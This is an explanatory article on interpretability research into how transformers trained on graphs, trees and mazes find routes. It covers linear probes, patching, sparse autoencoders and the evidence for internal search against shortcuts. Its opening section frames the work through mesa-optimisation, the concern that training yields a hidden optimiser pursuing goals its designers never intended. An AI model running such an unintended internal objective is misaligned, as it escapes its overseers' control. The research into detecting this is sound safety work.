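# How transformers trained on path-finding and mazes find their routes: internal search or learned shortcuts

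## What is the task, and what would show that a model searches?

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, connected by links called edges. Path-finding means finding a route from one node to another along the edges. A maze is the same problem on a grid, where each cell is a node and an edge joins two neighbouring cells if no wall separates them. Programmers have had reliable methods for solving this problem for decades. In recent years, several research groups have trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, to solve it, and have then examined the networks' internal workings to learn how they find a route.

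Training adjusts a transformer's weights until its outputs match the correct routes in the examples, but more than one internal procedure can produce those outputs. The transformer might follow the edges of each new graph until it reaches the goal, or it might rely on a cue that happens to point the right way in most of the training graphs. These procedures can be very hard to tell apart from the answers alone.

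### Where the question came from

Much of the early interest came from AI safety researchers. Some accounts of how an AI system could go wrong suppose that training produces a network that runs its own optimisation process, possibly with a goal its designers never intended. This is usually called mesa-optimisation. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) asked how anyone would recognise such a process in a transformer. It started from a definition in an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which describes an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. It acknowledged that nobody had a clear picture of what this would look like in a network that had learned it from data, and that transformers might just be using "a giant bag of heuristics". It suggested,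 among other things, training transformers on problems that seem to call for search, such as mazes and chess, and looking for it there.

A practical hope motivated this work. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for this kind of research), proposes to find an AI system's internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, find its internal search process, and aim the search at that concept. The plan requires a distinct search process that can be given a new target, and a network that navigates by many separate cues doesn't have one.

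Michael Ivanitskiy had tried to find search in a fairly large transformer trained on human chess games. That proved too ambitious, so he proposed mazes as a smaller case in *Understanding Search in Transformers*. A program can generate unlimited mazes with known solutions. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) reported early results. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) chose trees for *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. A tree is a graph in which every node has exactly one parent, except the root at the top, which has none. Only one route leads from the root to any goal, so the correct answer does not depend on which search algorithm a researcher has in mind.

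The choice of mazes rested on the team's belief that solving them robustly requires some kind of internal search, as stated in a follow-up proposal from the maze project, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*. Much of the later work in effect tests that belief. Others doubted that the idea of search was clear enough to investigate. *searching for searching for search*, a reply written mostly in 2022, concludes that the whole direction "seems conceptually fraught to the point that it may not be worth pursuing". Small graphs ease this difficulty a little, because one can write down exactly what a search would compute at each step.

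Path-finding also matters for a reason unrelated to mesa-optimisation. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) points out that it is equivalent to finding proofs in a very simple logic. If each edge is a rule of the form "if this, then that", a path is a proof, for instance from "Alice is a mammal" through "Alice is warm-blooded" to "Alice can shiver". A network that cannot find paths therefore cannot find such proofs.

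### From a graph to a row of tokens

Transformers read and produce tokens, the units into which a language model's text divides. In these experiments each node has a token of its own. Take a graph with seven nodes and the six edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F and F→G, where the arrow gives the direction of travel. The start is A, the goal is G, and the only route is A, C, F, G. A prompt for this graph might look like this:

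C F, A B, F G, B E, A C, B D | goal G | start A

The network has to continue with C, F and G. The prompt begins with the edge list, in random order. Brinkmann and colleagues used nearly this format, with binary trees of 16 nodes (no node has more than two children), the root as the start and a randomly chosen leaf, or dead end, as the goal. They shuffled the edges so that an edge's position in the list would not reveal its position in the tree. Saparov and colleagues also shuffled the node names, and asked for only the next node instead of the whole path. Their graphs are more general than trees because a node can have several parents, though following the arrows from a node never leads back to it.

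Maze prompts use grid coordinates as node names. In the format of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, each connection is two coordinates with an arrow token between them and a semicolon at the end. The full list is followed by the origin, the target and the path. Because each coordinate is a single token, the input doesn't show that (0,1) is next to (0,2), and the network can learn this only from training. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) uses lists of connections for some mazes and lists of walls for others. With a wall list, the network has to infer the edges from what the list omits.

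In all these set-ups, the graph is given in the prompt and changes from one example to the next. Researchers can also train a network on a single fixed graph and prompt it with only a start and a goal, so the network has to get the edges from its weights. A correct route is then weaker evidence of search, because the network may have memorized whole routes, or long pieces of them, during training and may not need to trace any edges when it answers.

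### Why the first step is the hard one

Once the path has reached C, the rest is lookup, because only one edge leaves C, to F, and only one edge leaves F. But two edges leave A, and the nearby nodes don't determine which to take, because the choice depends on G, three edges away. *Understanding Search in Transformers* presents this as the main appeal of mazes, since a network that reliably takes the right branch must in some sense have solved the maze before it produces its first token. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, draw the same contrast between one difficult node and many easy ones, for a graph of separate chains that meet at the start.

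Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested single predictions and found that their models were less accurate on the first choice than on a randomly chosen step between the endpoints. Their best model, trained on mazes with forks, got the first choice right in 86.7% of unseen 6×6 mazes of the standard type and the random step right in 99.2%. A second model, trained only on mazes without forks, scored 71.5% and 97.3% on new mazes of that sort. The 71.5% is worse than it sounds, because no cell in a maze without forks has more than two neighbours, so choosing at random between the neighbours of the start would be right at least half the time.

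In a graph with more forks, the model faces the same problem at each one, with a shorter distance left to the goal. Saparov and colleagues note that producing the path one node at a time does not remove the difficulty, because in the worst case the model can avoid a wrong turn only by searching within the forward pass that predicts the next node.

### What one forward pass can do

A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input to the prediction of a single next token. The network first turns every token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers (128 of them in the model of Brinkmann and colleagues). The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each vector:

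$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a small feed-forward network. Each layer adds to this running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

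Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query from the current vector and gives every position it can read a weight based on how well the contents there match the query. It then copies a mix of those contents in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. In most language models, a position can read only itself and earlier positions. Saparov and colleagues removed that restriction in their main experiments because the edge list is shuffled, so the edge that matters may well come later. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each possible token. The token with the highest logit becomes the next step of the path.

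*Searching for Search* discusses two features of this design that matter for search. First, information moves only upwards through the layers, so the number of layers puts a hard limit on how many steps can depend on one another. A six-layer network cannot repeat "go to the next node" until it arrives, as an ordinary program can. Second, each layer has its own weights, so if going from a node to its parent is useful five times in a row, training has to build that operation in five different layers. However, every layer works on all positions at once, which leaves room for a lot of parallel computation.

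### Search and shortcut on the six-edge graph

In these experiments, search is a computation that follows the given graph's edges over several steps to find which next node leads to the goal. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the right next node on most training graphs from cues such as a node's degree (its number of edges), without determining whether that node leads to the goal.

Forward search on the example starts at A and finds B and C one edge away, then D, E and F, then G. If the computation has recorded which branch led to each node, the record for G gives C as the first step. Backward chaining starts at the goal, G, and follows the edges back to F, then C, then A, the current position, so it also gives C as the first step. On a tree, backward chaining is much less work because each node has only one parent, so the dead ends at D and E never come up. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe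 the same two solutions for their chains and call the backward one straightforward. Brinkmann and colleagues found attention heads that take such backward steps and named them deduction heads.

Backward chaining on a tree and forward search both differ from a shortcut because their answers depend on an unbroken chain of edges between the current position and the goal. One could argue that backward chaining is not search, since it never compares candidates, and it probably would not qualify under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

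The child-and-leaf rule, which favours children of the current node that are not dead ends, has no such property. Brinkmann and colleagues found it in their model as a fallback and called it "one-step lookahead". On the six-edge graph it does not separate B from C, because B leads to D and E, C leads to F, and so neither is a dead end. A cruder rule, taking the child with more children, wrongly picks B.

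Shortcuts are hard to spot because even the crude rule is often right. If the goal is always a leaf, the six-edge graph has three possible goals, D, E and G, and B is the correct first step for two of them. A network that used the rule would be right two times out of three without using the goal. The child-and-leaf rule works particularly well on long paths in the 16-node trees, because those paths have fewer branches. Changing the goal but not the edges is an easy way to expose the crude rule. When the goal changes to D, the first step found by search changes from C to B, while the crude rule still gives B.

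How far ahead must a network look to get the first step right? Saparov and colleagues define the lookahead of a problem as

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}$$

where $|P|$ is the number of edges on the path from start to goal and the $S_i$ are the paths from the start that share no other node with it. In the example $|P|$ is 3 and the longest alternative, A to B to D or E, has two edges, so the lookahead is 2. After two steps the branch through B has run out without meeting G, and only C remains. A long path can therefore pose an easy problem, if all the wrong branches are short.

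### A map of the graph is not yet a route

Several of the studies look for a world model. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of the term from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner. For graphs and mazes, a world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of the graph or maze and plays a causal role in producing the network's output.

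A network can have a world model without searching, so evidence of a world model is not evidence of search. A network that follows the crude rule needs some record of the edges to find out which child has more children, and that record causally affects its output. If an experimenter removed B→E from the record, B and C would have one child each and the network would no longer prefer B, even though it does no search. Evidence of search would be something like a trace of F and then C in successive layers when the goal is G, or a stored set of nodes reachable from C that grows from layer to layer.

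A model can also solve mazes well without having a map that simple classifiers can read. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared many maze-solving models and found some like this, though the very best models did have a readable map. In the models where the classifiers failed, the edges may be present in a form the classifiers miss, or spread over many positions.

### What the tools can and cannot establish

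These simple classifiers are called linear probes. To test whether a network represents the edge C→F, a researcher runs it on thousands of graphs, some with that edge and some without, and records the activations (the numbers inside the network during the run) at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then trains a classifier on the activations to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on graphs that it did not train on, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a probe for "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero, which might actually be detecting the number of pieces on the board. Probe scores also need a baseline. Ivanitskiy and colleagues warn that a probe for a maze's outer wall reaches 100% by always predicting "wall", because the outer walls are always present. They also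 found that in one of their models, the maze became readable during the same stretches of training in which performance improved. They judged this suggestive but incomplete evidence that this internal map plays a causal role.

Activation patching tests whether a component affects the model's answer. It uses two prompts with different correct answers. Here, both prompts have the same six edges, but one has the goal G (first step C) and the other has the goal D (first step B). The experimenter runs the network on the G prompt and saves the output of one component, such as an attention head, then runs the network on the D prompt with that head's output replaced by the saved one. The experimenter then measures the logit for C minus the logit for B. If patching raises this difference, the head carries information that the choice depends on. That information could be the goal, an intermediate node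 such as F, or the finished answer C on its way to the output, and the test can't distinguish between these.

Causal scrubbing goes further and tests a claim about content. Suppose the hypothesis is that the head in the third layer writes the node two edges above the goal, which in the example is C. Then any other graph with C two edges above its goal should yield an equivalent output at that head, however different the graph is elsewhere. The experimenter swaps one output for the other and computes how much of the network's performance survives:

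$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{scrubbed} - L_{random}}{L_{model} - L_{random}}$$

Each $L$ on the right is a loss, which measures the prediction error of the network after the swap, of uniform guessing, or of the intact network. If the loss is 2.0 for guessing, 0.1 for the intact network and 0.2 after the swap, the result is 1.8 divided by 1.9, or about 95%. Brinkmann and colleagues regard a high value as stronger evidence than a patching result, because it supports a statement about what the activation represents. But it supports that statement only for the graphs tested. In their model, a hypothesis that was accurate on short paths failed in the last two layers on longer ones. A very detailed hypothesis can also pass too easily, because it treats so few activations as equivalent that the swaps change almost nothing.

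With all of these methods, researchers must first guess what to look for, but they can guess less with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a larger set of features, few of them active at once, and then rebuilds the vector from those features. Spies and colleagues expanded vectors of 512 numbers into about 2,000 features, of which 20 to 30 were active on average, and afterwards identified which features corresponded to which maze connections. A researcher can then switch a feature on or off. In the six-edge graph, switching on a feature for the missing edge B→G should change the route to A, B, G in a network trained on shortest paths.

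Such a result shows that the network uses its record of the edges, which supports the claim that it has a world model. It does not show how the network gets from that record to a route. The rebuilt vector could also lack something the network needs, so Spies and colleagues first checked that their models behaved the same with rebuilt vectors as with the originals.

### What each account predicts on new graphs

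The other source of evidence is how the network behaves on graphs unlike those in training. The table lists four kinds of change that recur in the experiments, and how a network would be expected to respond to each if it had memorised routes, used a shortcut based on counting edges, or searched.

| Change to the graph | Memorised routes | Shortcut from edge counts | Search along edges |
|---|---|---|---|
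| New graph of the same kind | Guesswork | Right about as often as in training | Right |
| Longer path | Guesswork | No fixed limit; right where the cue still holds | Right up to a distance set by the number of layers, then a drop |
| More edges | Guesswork | Depends on how the extra edges alter the counts | Right, if the network can handle the longer prompt |
| Different shape | Guesswork | Can be worse than chance | Right, if the search method suits the new shape |

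An ordinary test set contains new graphs of the same kind as the training graphs, so a shortcut that works on the training graphs will work just as well on the test set. A good score therefore rules out little except memorisation. It does rule out memorisation for the 16-node trees, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained on only a small fraction of all possible trees.

Longer paths are more informative because different search methods fail at different distances. If each layer after the first climbs one edge, a network with $k$ layers can climb $k-1$ edges, or five edges with six layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) includes a theoretical construction, for networks in which every position can read every other, that looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ edges ahead with $k$ layers. That is 9 edges with six layers and 129 with ten. If the chain between F and G is lengthened until the goal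 is eight edges from A, a six-layer network that climbs one edge per layer should fail where this construction succeeds. The failing network's accuracy may still stay above chance, because a network can use a shortcut when the goal is out of reach.

A failure is harder to interpret when the maze has more connections, because they make the prompt longer and the length alone may cause the failure. One of the models Spies and colleagues studied had learned a separate code for each position in the prompt, and it failed on mazes with more connections than it had met in training. When the researchers switched on the network's internal representations of additional maze connections, without lengthening the prompt, the model's route changed to fit in 35% of cases. So at least part of the mechanism for finding a route could handle more connections, even though the network as a whole failed when they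 were in the prompt.

Changing the shape of the test graphs is the hardest test for shortcuts. If every test graph has a large cluster of dead ends under B and the goal under C, a rule that picks the child with more children is always wrong, while a random choice would be right half the time. Changes of shape can also cause problems for search methods. If the edge D→F is added to the six-edge graph, F has two parents, C and D. Backward chaining from G then has to follow both or pick one, and if it picks D, it reaches A through B and returns a valid route that is one edge longer than the shortest. A network trained only on trees has never had to track two parents at once. Forward search from A still reaches F first through C.

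## Do maze-solving transformers build a map of the maze?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues generated their mazes with maze-dataset, a software library they wrote for the purpose. It creates mazes on a grid and writes each one out as tokens, together with its shortest route. Its main algorithm, randomised depth-first search, carves corridors through the grid until it has visited every cell. This leaves exactly one route between any two cells, so the maze is a tree. A variant then opens additional connections, each with a probability of 10%, which can create loops. Researchers have since used grid mazes to test large language models too, for example in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026).

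The team studied two models closely. The smaller, hallway, has six layers and about 1.2 million parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on 3 million mazes without forks. The larger, jirpy, has 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters and was trained on 5 million mazes of varying sizes with many forks. The team had both models write out full routes for 256 new mazes of each kind.

| Model and test mazes | Exactly the shortest route | Never crosses a wall | Ends at the target |
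|---|---|---|---|
| jirpy, 6×6 trees | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% |
| jirpy, 6×6 with some loops | 70.7% | 87.1% | 100.0% |
| jirpy, 7×7 trees | 29.3% | 29.7% | 98.4% |
| hallway, 6×6 without forks | 38.3% | 54.3% | 87.1% |
| hallway, 6×6 trees | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.5% |

Both models' paths usually end at the target, even when they have to cross a wall to get there. On 7×7 trees, jirpy reaches the target in 98.4% of mazes but avoids crossing walls in fewer than 30%. Reaching the target is weak evidence of navigation, because a model can learn to output the target last regardless of the steps before it. The drop on 7×7 mazes is also hard to interpret, because jirpy was trained on densely connected mazes only up to 6×6. A complete 7×7 tree has 48 connections, compared with 35 for a 6×6 tree, so its edge list is more than a third longer.

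### Reading the maze from one vector

On 6×6 mazes, jirpy respects the walls most of the time, so it must use the edge list somehow. To find out whether it assembles the list into a map, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on the vector at the last token of the prompt, a marker that opens the path. This token comes after the whole edge list, so attention heads could have copied every connection into it. Each layer got one probe for each of the four sides of each cell, or 144 probes for a 6×6 maze. A probe is a learned direction $p$, and it predicts a wall if

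$$r \cdot p > 0.5$$

where $r$ is the residual stream vector at that token.

The probes for jirpy were most accurate at layer 2 and got worse in later layers. Among the many other models tested, probes were over 90% accurate for those that solved mazes well and had a readable map, in four cases out of five at layer 2. In models that performed poorly, the map often appeared at later layers, and probe accuracy never exceeded 80%.

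An accuracy of 90% should be compared with the 65% that a probe could reach without any information about the particular maze. A 6×6 tree has 60 pairs of neighbouring cells, 35 of them connected, so a rule that predicts walls all around the outside and none inside would be right for 94 of the 144 sides. The best probes are well above that, so the vector does contain most of the maze. The paper's claim that one can "faithfully reconstruct the entire maze" is a bit overstated. Probes that were right about 95% of the interior walls would still get three of the 60 pairs wrong in a typical maze, and one wrong wall can be enough to spoil a route. The project's poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues), uses separate colours for missed and invented walls in its sample reconstructions.

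Hallway had no clear map of this kind. The poster concludes that a map doesn't form in a model that only needs to follow paths. This may be right, but the two models differ in other ways. Jirpy is eight times larger and was trained on more varied mazes. Its training counted only errors on the path, while hallway's counted those on the whole sequence. A cleaner test would be to train the same network on both kinds of maze.

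Both models also learned something about the grid itself. Before the first layer, each coordinate token has a vector, called its embedding, that is the same in every maze. After training, cells a short distance apart on the grid tend to have similar embeddings. Ivanitskiy and colleagues argue that this can't be because nearby cells appear close together in the prompt, since the edge list is in random order. That argument seems only partly convincing, because every connection still puts two neighbouring cells on either side of an arrow. The embeddings contain no information about the current maze's walls, so the model has to get that part of the map from the prompt.

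### Adjacency heads find the legal moves

To study how a model follows a path, the team measured how much each attention head directly contributes to the correct next token, using a method called direct logit attribution. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the contribution is

$$C_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,c) \in \mathcal{D}} \text{LayerNorm}(R_{l,h}(p)) \cdot (E(c) - r(c))$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts $p$ with correct next tokens $c$, $R_{l,h}(p)$ is the head's output, LayerNorm is a rescaling step, $E(c)$ is the embedding of the correct token and $r(c)$ is the average embedding of all the other tokens. A head scores highly if its output points towards the correct token's embedding and away from the average of the others. The measure is correlational and only helps to decide which heads to study further.

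Over 200 mazes, one head in hallway's last layer put most of its attention on cells exactly one step from the current position along the maze's corridors. The team called it an adjacency head. Some of its attention went to cells three, five or more steps away by corridor, always an odd number. This is probably because the head sometimes attends to a neighbouring cell on the other side of a wall, and two such cells are always an odd number of steps apart.

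An adjacency head can supply the list of legal moves, but it doesn't choose among them. This hardly matters in hallway's training mazes, which have no forks and so offer only one new cell after the first step. At a fork, another part of the model has to supply information about the target. Ivanitskiy and colleagues noticed another head, in an early layer, that attends to the marker just after the target. They suggest that a later head might use this to find the target and choose a branch, but they did not test the idea.

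The evidence also does not connect the map to the adjacency head, because the readable map is in jirpy and the head is in hallway, the model without such a map. The closest evidence of a link comes from applying the Tuned Lens to jirpy. This method trains a linear conversion for each layer to estimate what the network would output if it stopped there. In 50 generated routes, the estimated probability of connected neighbours rose after layer 2 relative to that of cells that merely touch on the grid. The map is clearest at about that point, but the timing does not show that the map causes the change. *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), a later workshop version, still calls the evidence for adjacency heads preliminary.

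The 2023 paper left for future work the test of editing the map to see whether the route changes. Spies and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, report that attempts to intervene on the directions found by linear probes had failed. The network may never use the map, or the probes may have found the wrong directions.

### How the first layer records a connection

Spies and colleagues trained new models to find out, using loop-free mazes placed inside a 7×7 grid. Some were fully connected 5×5 mazes and others were sparsely connected 6×6 mazes. Every coordinate of the 7×7 grid appeared in training, so unfamiliar tokens could not explain a failure on a larger maze. From many trained models, the team picked the best one for each of two ways of representing token order. Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters.

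The model nicknamed Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and uses learned positions, which add to each token a learned vector specific to its place in the sequence. Terry solves 94.3% and uses rotary positions, which rotate the queries and keys in each attention head by an angle that grows with the token's place. The match between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are, not on where they are in the prompt.

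In the prompt, each connection takes up four tokens, for example (1,2), an arrow, (1,3) and a semicolon. The semicolon is the same token for every connection, so at the outset its vector contains nothing about which cells came before it. The first layer changes that in three steps:

1. At each semicolon, certain heads attend to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two coordinates of the connection just listed. Three of the eight first-layer heads do this in Stan, and all four do it in Terry.
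2. Each of these heads multiplies the coordinate's vector by a fixed matrix, written $W_{OV}$, which determines what the head copies.
3. The network adds the results to the semicolon's vector, which now identifies the pair of cells.

In symbols, the record of a connection is the sum

$$\sum_{h,c} a_c^h\, W_{OV}^h\, t_c$$

where $c$ runs over the connection's two cells, $t_c$ is the embedding of cell $c$, and $a_c^h$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to it.

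Stan's heads split the cells into even and odd, like the colours of a chessboard. A cell is even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and odd otherwise, so every connection between neighbouring cells joins an even cell to an odd one. One head copies mostly even cells and another copies mostly odd cells. A third usually splits its attention between the two, but sometimes copies odd cells in place of the second. For the connection between (1,2) and (1,3), the first head supplies (1,3) and the second supplies (1,2), whichever cell the prompt lists first. Terry's heads also seem to specialise in even or odd cells, but only within particular regions of the grid, and the pattern is much less tidy.

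Stan's pattern also shifts at around the hundredth token. After that, the heads at each semicolon attend five and seven places back, to the coordinates of the previous connection. The 24 connections of a complete 5×5 maze fill 96 tokens, which is about where the shift occurs, though this may be a coincidence. Later layers could still use the records if they depend on which connections are present rather than on which semicolon holds each one.

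### One feature in Terry, two in Stan

Attention patterns show where information probably goes, but not what form it takes when it reaches later layers. Spies and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream just after the first layer. To find the features for a connection, they first compared mazes with and without it. This worked only some of the time, because adding or removing a connection can also change the route, and with it the features related to the route.

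They used decision trees instead, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether feature 250 is above a certain value. For each possible connection, the team trained a tree to predict whether the connection was present from the features active at the semicolon after it. Each tree was trained on 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without. When a tree succeeded, the team could tell from its questions which features matter.

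In Terry, the trees nearly always needed only one feature, because each connection had its own. Feature 250, for instance, represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). In Stan, the trees needed two features, one specific to the connection and another, feature 1422, that appeared in the code for every connection. A second autoencoder trained on Stan produced the same two-part code, so the pattern is probably not an accident of one training run.

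The two-part code could explain the earlier failures. For each connection, a linear probe finds the direction that best separates mazes with the connection from mazes without it. If the network records the connection as a combination of a shared part and a specific part, this direction will usually contain some of both. Pushing the vector along it then changes the shared part, which the records of all the other connections also depend on. The result may not resemble a valid record of anything. Spies and colleagues suspect that the shared part arises because Stan does not fully separate the map from its position vectors.

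This is plausible, but they did not test it on jirpy. Jirpy's probes also read the map at the marker that opens the path, while the new features are at the semicolons. If the later layers get their information about the maze from the semicolons, editing a copy at the marker might do little, even if the direction was good.

In Stan, the autoencoder's features closely matched the sum given above for what the heads write, but only after the team subtracted 0.6 times the shared feature from each specific one. They chose 0.6 to make the match as good as possible, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. A second check needed fewer assumptions. They replaced each head's output at a semicolon with its average over 500 examples without the connection, and measured how the features changed. The features for a connection changed when they patched the heads expected to write it,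 with the same chessboard division. In Terry, patching also had clear effects, but it was difficult to tell which head did what.

### Adding and removing connections

To add a connection, the researchers set its feature to the highest value they had observed for it at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the prompt has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. An intervention counted as successful if the model then produced the right route for the edited maze. They ran 200 examples for each connection and counted only those in which the model's original route had been correct.

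Terry's routes often followed the edited map. In one example, switching on feature 250 added a connection between (1,2) and (1,3) to the map, and Terry's route changed to use it. Adding any connection to a fully connected maze without loops creates a loop, and neither model had trained on mazes with loops. So Terry's route-finding method works on at least some mazes with more than one route to the target.

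Adding connections worked better than removing them, and Spies and colleagues suggest that the network may rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Differences in how connections were added and removed could also produce this result. An added connection appears at every semicolon, 24 times in a complete 5×5 maze, while a removal deletes a single record. The coordinates of a removed connection also remain in the prompt, where later layers could still read them directly. No text in the prompt conflicts with an added connection, because the edge list includes only connections that exist. The strength of the feature also matters, since switching it on at a fixed value of 10 was mostly less effective than using its observed maximum.

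Only Terry allows a fair comparison between adding and removing connections. A removal test needs a prompt with an extra connection to remove, and Stan already fails on such prompts. Every removal test on Stan failed for this reason, so these failures don't show how Stan uses its map.

Stan can use an additional connection when a feature supplies it but not when the prompt does, because each connection in the prompt adds four tokens and moves everything after it four places along. On a maze with more connections than any in training, the target and the path end up at places whose position vectors received little or no training. Switching on a feature changes the map without moving any tokens, so the later layers still receive familiar positions. Terry avoids most of this problem because its attention depends on the distance between tokens. Of the models that Spies and colleagues trained,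 only those with rotary positions could handle longer edge lists at all.

Stan's success rate for added connections was the 35% mentioned earlier. A random disturbance would rarely produce the correct route through the edited maze, so this is good evidence that the map plays a causal role. But the edit still failed about two times out of three, perhaps partly because switching on a specific feature at a semicolon that already holds another connection puts two records in one place.

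### From the map to a route

Stan and Terry therefore have world models in the sense defined earlier, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence from linear probes alone. But neither maze study identifies the computation that turns the map into a route.

The interventions rule out memorised routes, because a model that had memorised them would not switch to a new one when a feature changed. They are less useful for distinguishing search from a shortcut. Suppose a model always moved to the open neighbouring cell nearest the target on the grid. Adding a connection that led towards the target would change its route too, and the new route might happen to be correct. This rule would often fail in a winding maze, so it can't easily account for Stan's 96.6%, but it could account for some of the successful edits. The most informative cases would be those in which editing a connection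 far from the start changes the first step.

If Stan and Terry traced one edge per layer after the first, they could follow only five edges in a forward pass, but a route in a 5×5 maze can have up to 24. They may cover several edges per layer, or they may not need to trace the whole route, since many wrong branches end after a cell or two. Jirpy's accuracy stayed roughly level as the correct path got longer, which is some evidence against a fixed limit of one edge per layer, though short wrong branches could also explain this.

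Some later work on mazes examines recurrent transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studies one with 27 million parameters, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), on 30×30 mazes. The HRM receives the whole grid and marks the whole route at once instead of cell by cell. It keeps two sets of vectors, a fast state and a slow state that it updates less often, and it can refine its answer over 16 rounds.

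Rodrigues and Kang found that most of the route forms in the first update and then changes little. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, likewise report that when HRM solves a maze, it nearly always finds the solution very early. Because route-finding is largely over by the end of the first round, experiments that compare one round with the next miss most of it.

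Rodrigues and Kang could still show where HRM stores the route. When they replaced the fast state with one from a different maze, from the fifth round onwards, the share of valid routes fell by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the last round, when it lowered the share by 26 points. Linear probes on either state predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model had found a valid route, but deleting the probes' directions did no more damage than deleting random ones.

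Sparse autoencoders did not isolate a small set of crucial features either. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of valid routes by 2.99 points, compared with 3.35 points for 50 random features, a difference too small to be meaningful. In Terry, by contrast, one feature controls one connection, but the experiments tested different things. Spies and colleagues picked features that matched particular connections and predicted how the route should change. Rodrigues and Kang ranked features by how active they were and measured the general damage, so HRM could contain connection features that their test would not reveal.

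Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, built a related network in which a single transformer updates both states, and they converted each state into a maze picture after every update. The slow state always showed a complete proposal, even when it was wrong. The fast state left some cells undecided, and the locations of these cells changed from one update to the next. Attention was also more local in the fast updates. This apparent division of labour, with one process working out details while another settles the route, doesn't seem to be essential for solving mazes. When Shen and colleagues gave both updates the same input, the visible division nearly disappeared, but average accuracy fell only from about 73% to 70%, and most of the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

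Researchers have made more progress with other puzzles and other kinds of network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a planning algorithm inside a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. In one test, the researchers changed the network's weights so that its plan signals travelled further without fading, and the network then solved the test level. The paper makes the same criticism of earlier maze research, that it found representations without analysing the learned algorithm.

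*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* reports a map of the board and part of a solving method in an eight-layer transformer trained on Sudoku. The network organises the board by rows, columns and boxes, and a small set of neurons in its last layer detects "naked singles", cells where only one digit is still possible. The equivalent circuit in a maze-solving transformer would probably be harder to find, because the right choice at a fork can depend on a connection on the far side of the maze, while a naked single depends only on the cell's own row, column and box.

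## How does a transformer work backwards from the goal?

Researchers have traced much of the computation that turns a tree's edge list into a route, and have got further with trees than with mazes. Brinkmann and colleagues found that their network starts at the goal and climbs towards the current position, one edge per layer. If the goal is too far away for this, the network joins stretches of path it has worked out at other positions in the prompt. For many of the remaining trees, it can use the child-and-leaf rule described earlier.

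Two of the researchers had seen signs of the climbing at a hackathon the year before. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) plotted a similar network's attention on one tree. Positions in the path attended to the goal in the first layer, to the edge ending at the goal in the second, and to the next edge up in the third. In later layers the pattern was harder to read.

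### A network with one head per layer

The network in the 2024 paper has six layers with one attention head each, and about 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 of their 16-node binary trees. They report that it produced exactly the right path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

Having only one head per layer makes the network much easier to study. In each layer, a position can receive information from the rest of the prompt only through that head, and in the climbing layers the head puts nearly all its attention on a single position. The researchers could therefore often trace information to its source from the attention weights alone. They also gave each node two tokens, one for the start of an edge and one for the end, so the token itself identifies the node's role.

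Each edge in the prompt is three tokens: its start node, its end node and a separator. The network predicts the first step of the path at the last position, which holds the root. Each new step then takes the last position, and the network predicts the next step from there.

### Climbing one edge per layer

The six-edge graph from earlier, with start A and goal G, is small enough to follow through the layers:

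1. In layer 1, the head at the end node of each edge attends one token back and copies the starting node. The position of G in the edge F→G then holds both F and G. At the last position of the prompt, the head attends to the goal and copies G.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position attends to the edge that ends in G and copies its starting node, F.
3. In layer 3, the head attends to the edge that ends in F and copies C.
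4. In layer 4, the head attends to the edge that ends in C and copies A. This is the current position, so the chain is complete.

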